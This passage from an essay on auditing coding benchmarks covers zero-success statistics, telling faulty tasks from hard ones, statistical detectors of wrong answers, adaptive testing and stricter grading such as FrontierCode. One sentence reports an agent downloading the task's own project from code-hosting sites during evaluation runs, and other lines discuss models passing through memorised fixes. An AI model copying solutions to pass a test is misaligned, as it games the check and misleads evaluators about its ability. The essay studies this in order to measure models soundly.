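Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) tried something similar in *DARE*, using nine hard tasks from SWE-bench-style benchmarks. They helped an agent with the aspect of each task that contributed most to its predicted difficulty, such as locating the code, and the success rate rose from 54.7% to 79.6%. But the agent already solved these tasks fairly often without help, so the result doesn't show whether hints would work for diagnosing tasks with no passes.

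### What zero successes prove

If a model still has no passes, the designer can give it more attempts. Suppose its true success rate is p. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failed attempts, with no successes | Highest success rate still compatible |
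|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Even 64 failures don't show that a task is impossible. If the true success rate is 1%, there is a 53% chance of seeing no success in 64 attempts. The failures put an upper limit of 4.6% on the success rate, but only for the model, scaffold and settings that produced them. If eight models each fail eight attempts, that limit applies to their average success rate, and any one of them could have a rate as high as 31%.

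*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, reports that its baseline agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Modified versions of the agent then solved seven of those tasks at least once, in 10 of 664 runs. The paper doesn't count the seven tasks as gains, because the baseline could have missed them by chance. A task that it solves in one run out of ten, on average, has a 43% chance of staying unsolved in eight runs.

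Further attempts at a task usually give the same result as earlier ones. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) analysed four sets of runs and found an intraclass correlation of at least 0.71 in each, meaning that most of the variation in outcomes was between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. A rare success is still valuable because, if the designer reads it and finds an honest, correct solution, it shows that the tests accept at least one solution that a model can produce.

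The same arithmetic applies to a task that looks saturated. Passing 64 out of 64 attempts shows only that the success rate is above 95.4%, at 95% confidence.

### Other models, failed attempts and recall

The designer should next try the task on models outside the original group. If a stronger model passes a task that the others failed, the task is more likely hard than faulty, unless that model has memorised the fix. A task that all the others passed probably still requires some skill if a weaker model fails it.

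Comparisons like these work because the tasks that are harder for strong agents are mostly harder for weak ones too. Lee and colleagues split 125 agents on SWE-bench Verified into a stronger and a weaker half, and ranked the 500 tasks by each half's failure rate. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89. A task that only the weaker agents pass is a clear exception to this pattern and is worth examining closely.

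Failed attempts often show what went wrong. Varied mistakes in the central part of the work suggest a hard task. If several models independently write the same reasonable solution and the tests reject it each time, the task is more likely to be faulty. Dan and colleagues had a language model read the failed runs of four agent configurations and attribute each failure to the model or the task. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which an earlier comparison of instructions, tests and reference solutions had missed. Such checks require evaluators to keep the attempts, but according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, they routinely discard such records after calculating the total scores.

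A designer can start by reading the tasks that look easy but that no agent has solved. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found 55 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of 19 agents had solved. Twelve of them need changes to only one file and no more than ten lines. A short fix can be hard to find, but overly strict tests would also leave a task unsolved.

Model judges need checking too. When Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used a panel of them on 53 contested attempts, the judges were unanimous on 48 but agreed with the human labels on only 41. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three model judges reviewed patches by 35 agents on SWE-bench Verified. On the same tasks, they accepted patches that had failed the tests 21 to 26 percentage points more often from the stronger half of the agents than from the weaker half. The study counts these acceptances as errors, though some of the patches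 may have been correct. A designer who relied on the judges alone could still excuse strong models' failures too readily.

For tasks that models pass, the last check is whether they already knew the answer or found it during the run. A recall probe can show that a model has seen the solution, and a disguised version of the task can show whether the model depends on that memory. Logs can reveal copying. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25.

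### Why failures mean something different as models improve

The likely reason for a failure changes as models get better, even if the benchmark stays the same. Suppose a benchmark has 420 sound tasks and 80 that no model can pass because they are faulty. If a model solves a share s of the sound tasks, faulty tasks make up this share of its failures:

80 / [80 + 420(1 − s)].

| Sound tasks solved | Benchmark score | Sound tasks failed | Faulty tasks as a share of failures |
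|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 420 | 16% |
| 50% | 42.0% | 210 | 28% |
| 90% | 75.6% | 42 | 66% |
| 99% | 83.2% | about 4 | 95% |

A failure is probably due to difficulty when models solve half the sound tasks, and probably due to a fault when they solve nine tenths. Real models pass some faulty tasks because they guess or have memorized what the tests require, so the share of failures due to faults rises more slowly as models improve, but it still rises. If the model in the third row also passed a quarter of the faulty tasks, faulty tasks would still make up 59% of its failures.

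A designer should therefore repeat the audit as models improve, starting with the failures of the strongest ones. Faulty tasks can also distort the ranking most among strong models, because those models have few other failures. For example, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 went from the third-lowest score to the second-highest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after a revision removed the invalid questions.

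### A detector for wrong answers

With results from many models, a designer can also search for faulty tasks statistically. Land and Bikel do this with the four-parameter logistic model:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Ability θ, difficulty b and slope a (the discriminant, which Land and Bikel call discrimination) have the same roles as before, and c is the lower limit from the three-parameter model. The new parameter, d, is an upper limit, the probability that an extremely strong model gets credit. A hard but sound task has a high b and a d close to 1, because a strong enough model will pass it. A low d means even the best models will often fail.

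These limits depend on two grading error rates, r, the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and f, the share of wrong solutions that they accept. As the true pass rate rises from 0 to 1 with ability, the observed rate rises from f to 1 − r. The lower limit c therefore equals f and the upper limit d equals 1 − r, as long as the error rates are the same for every model. Overly strict tests lower the top of the curve, and lax tests raise the bottom.

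In practice, estimates of d rank suspicious questions poorly. Of the 19,164 questions that Land and Bikel fitted, 12,357 had a d above 0.999 and 151 had one of practically zero, so many questions tied. The fitting program could also get stuck on a misleading value between these extremes.

They therefore fit each question twice, keeping the models' abilities fixed. One fit forces d to be 1, so the curve can only rise with ability, and the other forces d to be 0, so it can only fall. The program chooses the best a, b and c in each case. The detector's score is the difference in average log-likelihood per model, a measure of how well each curve matches the results:

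Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1).

A positive score means that stronger models' answers are more likely to differ from the official answer. On the invented date task, which only the two weaker models passed, a falling curve can fit the results perfectly, with a log-likelihood of 0. The best-fitting rising curve is flat at one half, with a log-likelihood of ln 0.5, or −0.69. The date task therefore scores 0.69, and the cache task, with the opposite results, scores −0.69. On the string and compiler tasks, both curves can fit almost perfectly, so the score is about 0. The detector can't distinguish a hard task from a faulty one if every model fails it.

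Land and Bikel used 114 models from 2023 to 2026 and seven benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and preference questions, which ask which of several responses is best. Excluding questions with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 highest-scoring questions had a wrong official answer. GPT-5.4 made most of these judgements by weighing other models' arguments, so the figure depends partly on its reliability. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the official answer, reached 91.5%.

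The detector needs a large and varied group of models. Its precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. It can also flag sound questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, it flagged six of 165, apparently because weaker models guessed while stronger ones settled on the same tempting wrong answer.

#### Would it work on code that runs?

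Land and Bikel's data included some code, but the models only chose between finished programs and wrote none themselves. In RM-Bench, unit tests had determined which of two programs was correct, and the detector flagged about 10% to 12% of these comparisons. Some of the flagged comparisons involved buggy programs that had passed the unit tests, so the method can expose lax tests indirectly.

One of their findings would probably not carry over to coding tasks. Every generative model disagreed with the official answer on 27 questions. By their analysis, 22 of these had a wrong official answer and the other five had no clear best one, so none was merely hard. Each question had two to four options, so some of more than a hundred models should be right by luck, and it is very suspicious when all of them fail. Unanimous failure is quite normal on a coding task because a random guess almost never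 passes.

The method could still help with coding tasks that weaker models pass more often than stronger ones, like the cosine function task. SWE-bench Verified has public results for well over a hundred agents, which may be enough to try it, although many share the same models. Truong and colleagues use a related approach that flags questions with unusually low or negative correlations with the other questions or the total score. Across nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and medicine, up to 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws.

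### Can a designer predict difficulty before running any models?

Several studies have tried to predict the difficulty of a coding task from its text and files. In *Agent psychometrics*, a language model grades each task on traits such as how much specialist knowledge it requires, and a linear formula converts the grades into a predicted difficulty.

The table shows how well the predictions worked on tasks left out of the fitting, measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. GSO is a benchmark on making code run faster.

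| Benchmark | Agent's average score only | With the instructions | With repository, tests and solution too | Model fitted to the actual results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.932 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 | 0.916 |

The instructions alone improve predictions on three of the four benchmarks, but the other materials usually add more information. Predictions are weaker for a benchmark that no agent has run on yet. In that case, the best method reached 0.696 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 0.571 for a baseline that used only each model's average score.

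The first column also shows that an AUC above 0.7 can be less impressive than it looks, because that column contains information only about which agents are better, not about the tasks. Lee and colleagues cite Krsteski and Meyer, who found that AUC can reach 0.715 even if every task gets the same predicted difficulty. Lee and colleagues therefore compare the predicted and actual order of the tasks by difficulty. Using 151 features of the instructions, code, tests and reference solution, they got rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.62 on benchmark sets left out of the fitting.

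Al-Haque and Johnson avoid the problem by using a single model. They predicted whether it would solve a task at least once, with an AUC of 0.863. The most predictive features were how scattered the reference solution's changes were and how large the project was. However, they split the data by task rather than by project, so the predictor could learn which projects tend to have hard tasks and might do worse on new projects.

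Predicted difficulty can help a designer choose which tasks to audit. A task that is predicted to be easy but that every model fails is a good candidate. The prediction can't replace the audit, because the predictors' training data includes failures on faulty tasks. For example, one feature Lee and colleagues use is the number of names in the reference solution that are missing from the issue. In the pylint task with the function `get_annotation`, a missing name made the task unfair, but a predictor could count it as a sign of difficulty.

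### Patterns to expect

The table gives the usual results of each check, but a task can combine several patterns. For example, models that have memorized the fix may pass a task with over-strict tests while all the others fail.

| Check | Mastered | Leaked | Hard | Faulty: over-strict tests or missing details | Faulty: lax tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | High | High for models with access to the solution | Low | Usually low | Higher than it should be |
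| Reference solution | Passes | Passes | Passes | Usually passes | Passes |
| Other correct solutions | Pass | Pass | Pass | Some fail | Pass |
| Deliberately wrong solutions | Fail | Fail | Fail | Usually fail | Some pass |
| People using the same instructions | Succeed | Depends on difficulty | Experts succeed, given time | Write correct solutions that fail | Can pass despite mistakes |
| Adding details the tests require | Little change | Little change | Little change | Sharp rise | Little change |
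| More attempts | Nearly all pass | Nearly all pass | Occasional passes | Mostly the same failure | Correct and wrong solutions both pass |
| Stronger models | Pass | Depends on access | Begin to pass | Often still fail | Pass |
| Weaker models | Begin to fail | Pass if they have access | Fail | Fail, or sometimes do better | Often pass |
| Failed attempts | Few, with ordinary mistakes | Mostly from models without access | Varied mistakes in the main work | Reasonable solutions rejected repeatedly | Few, with obvious mistakes |
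| Disguising the task and blocking access to the solution | Little change | Pass rate falls | Little change | Falls if passes relied on memory | Little change |

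## Should tasks that do not separate models be removed?

Whether to remove them depends on what the benchmark is for. A sound task that every model passes, or every model fails, adds nothing to a ranking, and it still costs money to run. But the same task can be valuable to someone who wants to know whether a model can do a particular job. (Faulty tasks need repair or removal for either purpose.)

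### Ranking models and testing competence

A ranking depends on differences between models, but a competence test compares each model with a fixed standard, so it can be useful even when all the models do equally well or badly. For example, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. This result doesn't help rank the six models, but a manager needs to know it before handing over the work.

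The gap between two models' scores also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Suppose two models attempt 100 tasks. Both pass 80, only the stronger one passes another 10, and neither passes the last 10. The table shows their scores after an evaluator removes the tasks both pass, and then also the tasks both fail. The last two columns add a much weaker model, which passes only 60 of the 80 easy tasks, and a future model that passes everything.

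| Tasks kept | Stronger | Weaker | Gap in points | Much weaker model | Future model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 90% | 80% | 10 | 60% | 100% |
| 20, without the shared passes | 50% | 0% | 50 | 0% | 100% |
| 10, without the shared failures either | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100% |

The gap grows from 10 points to 100, although neither the models nor the evidence that one is better has changed. In every row, the stronger model wins all ten tasks on which the two differ, so McNemar's test gives the same p-value, 0.002.

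Removing tasks magnifies differences due to chance as much as real ones. If one model had won seven of the ten tasks and the other had won three, the gap would be 4 points on the full benchmark and 40 points on the ten tasks alone. The p-value would be 0.34 in both cases, so a reader who saw only the 40-point gap could easily mistake chance for a large difference in skill.

Removing tasks that do not separate the models makes the benchmark cheaper to run. If all tasks cost the same, the ten-task version costs a tenth as much. Precision improves only if the evaluator spends the savings on more tasks that separate the models, or also removes tasks whose results vary at random, like the flaky task in the first invented benchmark.

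### What removal throws away

Tasks that all the models pass still provide evidence of minimum competence. Suppose a company needs a model to edit configuration files, and an evaluator chooses 80 typical tasks of that kind before testing. If a model passes all 80, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 3.7% of such tasks. If several models pass them all, the company can choose the cheapest. Removing the tasks because they don't separate the models would remove the evidence for that choice.

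Easy tasks can also reveal regressions, where a new version of a model gets worse at something the old one could do. For example, an update to the weaker model in the table might let it pass four of the ten tasks that only the stronger model used to pass, but make it fail four of the 80 easy ones. Its score on the full benchmark would stay at 80%, while its score on the ten-task version would rise from 0% to 40%. Only the results on the easy tasks would show what the update broke. Running all 80 every time may be too expensive, but a random sample of 20 would include at least one of the four new failures about 69% of the time.

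Tasks that every current model fails show buyers what they can't yet rely on models to do, and help researchers decide what to work on. They also let the benchmark measure future progress. In the table, the future model beats the stronger one by 10 points on the full benchmark but ties with it on the ten-task version. The two weaker models also tie on the ten-task version, although one passes 20 more easy tasks. The ten tasks were ideal for comparing the original pair, but they can't distinguish either model from the one closest to it in ability.

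### Choosing different tasks for each model

An evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping all the tasks but giving each model only those that are informative about it. Hofmann and colleagues' Fluid Benchmarking method does this using each task's difficulty and discrimination, estimated from other models' results. It repeatedly gives a new model the unused task with the most Fisher information at the model's current ability estimate, and updates that estimate after every answer.

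In adaptive testing, a correct answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one. Because each model mostly gets questions it has about an even chance of answering correctly, strong and weak models may get similar shares right. Evaluators therefore have to compare the models' estimated abilities instead of their raw scores.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six language models during training, using 61 to 94 saved versions of each. The six benchmarks covered general knowledge, reasoning, common sense and school mathematics. The table compares the method with two simpler ones that choose questions at random. One reports the share of questions answered correctly, and the other estimates the model's ability.

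| Measure | Method | 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | Random, share correct | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random, ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Variation between steps | Random, share correct | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random, ability | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
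| Correlation with training progress | Random, share correct | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| | Random, ability | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The first measure is how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another test of the same capability. The second is the sum of all the rises and falls in the score during training, divided by the net change, so a steady rise would give about 1. The third is how consistently the score rose during training.

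Most of the improvement in predicted rank came from estimating ability, while most of the reduction in variation came from choosing the questions adaptively. With 500 questions, choosing them adaptively hardly improved the predicted ranks but still more than halved the variation.

The method also selected fewer mislabelled questions. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set. The method rarely picks questions with low discriminants, and many mislabelled questions are in that group.

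It can also keep a benchmark useful for longer. Near the end of one model's training, its share of correct answers on the common-sense test HellaSwag stopped rising clearly, but its estimated ability kept going up. For another model, reaching a fixed precision took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

None of the six benchmarks tests coding, but Bulut's similar procedure worked well on SWE-bench Verified. Adaptive testing can be slow with coding agents because a single task can take hours, and the test has to wait for each result before choosing the next task. An evaluator could reduce the delay by choosing tasks in small batches.

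The method also depends on the models used for the first fit. If all of them failed a set of tasks, those tasks get practically the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model soon reaches that set, and the fit can't be used to rank those tasks by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the fit regularly with new results, which is only possible if someone has kept the tasks that no model could solve.

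### How much headroom is left?

A designer deciding which tasks to keep might want to know how much they can still reveal about better models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated this with a measure called local efficiency headroom. It is the slope of a task's curve at the ability of the best model tested. In the four-parameter logistic model, where c is the lower limit of the curve and d the upper limit, the slope is

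H = a(P − c)(d − P)/(d − c).

Here P is the best model's chance of passing and a is the discriminant. A high value means a slightly better model would be noticeably more likely to pass. Zhou and colleagues used results from 12 models to calculate the average for 11 benchmarks, four of which are shown in the table. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of short Python problems, while GSM8K covers school mathematics and GPQA Diamond covers science.

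| Benchmark | Mean difficulty | Mean discriminant | Mean headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.79 | 1.53 | 0.0038 |
| HumanEval | −0.64 | 1.45 | 0.0046 |
| MBPP | −0.35 | 1.36 | 0.0071 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.0142 |

HumanEval ranked ninth of the 11 benchmarks for headroom and MBPP fourth, but both had almost none left for the best of these models, which are now far behind the leaders. At these slopes, one more unit of ability would raise the expected score by about 0.5 percentage points on HumanEval and 0.7 on MBPP.

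In this table, the benchmarks with the highest discriminants have the least headroom. GPQA Diamond has the lowest mean discriminant of the 11 benchmarks and about three times as much headroom as HumanEval. Removing the tasks with the lowest discriminants could therefore remove many that still separate the best models.

Zhou and colleagues saw this happen when they selected questions for a smaller benchmark. Across a mixed group of weak and strong models, the variance in scores was about four times as high on the 1,000 questions with the highest discriminants as on the full set. When they left out the weak models, the variance on those 1,000 questions fell to zero, so the questions separated weak models from strong ones but not the strong ones from each other.

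Choosing 1,000 questions by Fisher information worked much better. The strong models' ranking on those questions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on public leaderboards based on human preferences, compared with 0.24 for the full set of 41,871 questions. However, the question parameters came from results that included those same models, so the selection may work better for them than for new models. Twelve models are also very few for estimating four parameters per question.

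The word "headroom" can also mislead, because the measure depends only on the slope around the current best model. For example, if the best model's ability is 3, two tasks with difficulties of −2 and 8, each with a discriminant of 2 and lower and upper limits of 0 and 1, both have a headroom of about 0.0001. The first is so easy that better models can't improve on it. Removing every task with low headroom would also remove the second, which is far too hard for the best model today but could separate much stronger models later.

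### Grading on a finer criterion

A benchmark can hold solutions to a stricter standard instead of replacing its tasks. FrontierCode does this by grading a model's change on whether the project's maintainers would merge it, meaning accept it into their code. Cognition, which created the benchmark, sells the coding agent Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure coding skill. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Devin is also one of the scaffolds the models run in.

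The first version of FrontierCode, which appeared in June 2026, has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The maintainers who wrote the tasks spent more than 40 hours on each. They divided the grading criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and less serious points such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted share of the available points.

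Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks limit how much of the project a model may change, or confirm that the tests it writes fail on the old code. A language model judges style and design, and can also adapt the tests to a solution that uses different names.

One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that every warning in a program should use. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program prints the same text as it would with the maintainer's version, so ordinary tests of the output would not separate the two solutions. Claude's solution still fails a blocker because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` could affect only the first line. Whether the flaw deserves a score of zero is a matter of judgement, and another project's maintainer might have accepted the change and fixed it later.

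Lu and colleagues reported results for three nested sets: the 50 hardest tasks, the 100 hardest and all 150. Subtracting each set's results from those of the next larger set gives scores for three separate groups of 50. These scores are approximate because the published ones are rounded and a model's best reasoning effort may differ between sets.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in points |
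|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% | 9.6 |
| Middle 50 | about 55% | about 28% | about 27 |
| Easiest 50 | about 87% | about 79% | about 8 |

The middle group separates these two models most, but the hardest group soon became more useful. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode at release, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8. The 13.4% matches Opus 4.8's score on the hardest 50 tasks. A designer who had dropped those tasks in June for their low scores would have missed the 16-point difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

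A stricter criterion doesn't widen every gap, though. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 10.6 points on SWE-Bench Pro but by only 7.1 on the hardest FrontierCode tasks.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark. It has 43% more blockers, draws on 55% more projects, and has reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. Some blockers test thoroughness, for instance by requiring a model to fix a bug everywhere it occurs, even if the prompt mentions only one place.

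| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

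The range of scores grew from 10.7 points to 27.8, mainly because the top two models pulled away from the rest. Those two are still only 2.7 points apart. Because the tasks changed at the same time, the wider range can't show how much the stricter criteria contributed. Regrading the old solutions with the new kinds of blockers would be a better test of their effect.

The best score has already risen again, to 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

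Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere they give 81% as the reduction in all grading errors. Outsiders can't easily check the figure, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination.

### Publishing results task by task

If evaluators publish every model's result on every task, they don't have to decide for everyone which tasks matter. Readers can then rank models on the tasks where their results differ, or look only at the tasks that resemble a particular job.

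Total scores aren't enough for either purpose. If two models score 90% and 80% on 100 tasks, the stronger one may have won ten tasks and lost none, as in the invented example, or won 20 and lost ten. The p-value is 0.002 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, so the same totals can be strong or rather weak evidence of a difference.

Results for each task can also show that a benchmark separates models for the wrong reason. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* analyses 1,000 questions from a test of basic deduction, in which a model must work out which animal another animal fears. The questions fell into three groups according to which models answered them correctly, and these groups matched almost perfectly with which animal was the correct answer. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were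 in another. The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name. Such a question could have a high discriminant without measuring deduction well.

To show that sharing such data is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions and tasks. It uses one format for the original question, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and the score.

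A possible objection to publishing tasks and responses is that it makes contamination worse. The paper argues that developers can filter known benchmark material out of their training data, and that outsiders can check for contamination more easily when they know what a benchmark contains. But filtering depends on developers' cooperation, and copies of solutions can spread in forms that filters miss. The paper also accepts compromises such as restricted access, private test sets and delayed release.

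The owner of a private coding benchmark could publish each model's result on each task, identifying the tasks only by number, and reveal very little about their content. Readers could then count the tasks on which two models differ, estimate how well each task separates strong models from weak ones, and find the tasks that no model passes. They couldn't check whether those tasks are fair, so the owner would also need to let independent reviewers see them.

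The other objection is the extra work. Evaluators already have the responses, so they don't need to run the models again, but someone has to convert, check and store the data. The paper argues that a shared format and archive would reduce this work for each research group. For coding agents the records can be very large, because one attempt may include hundreds of commands and their output. An evaluator who can't publish full records can still publish the pass/fail results, which take up almost no space.
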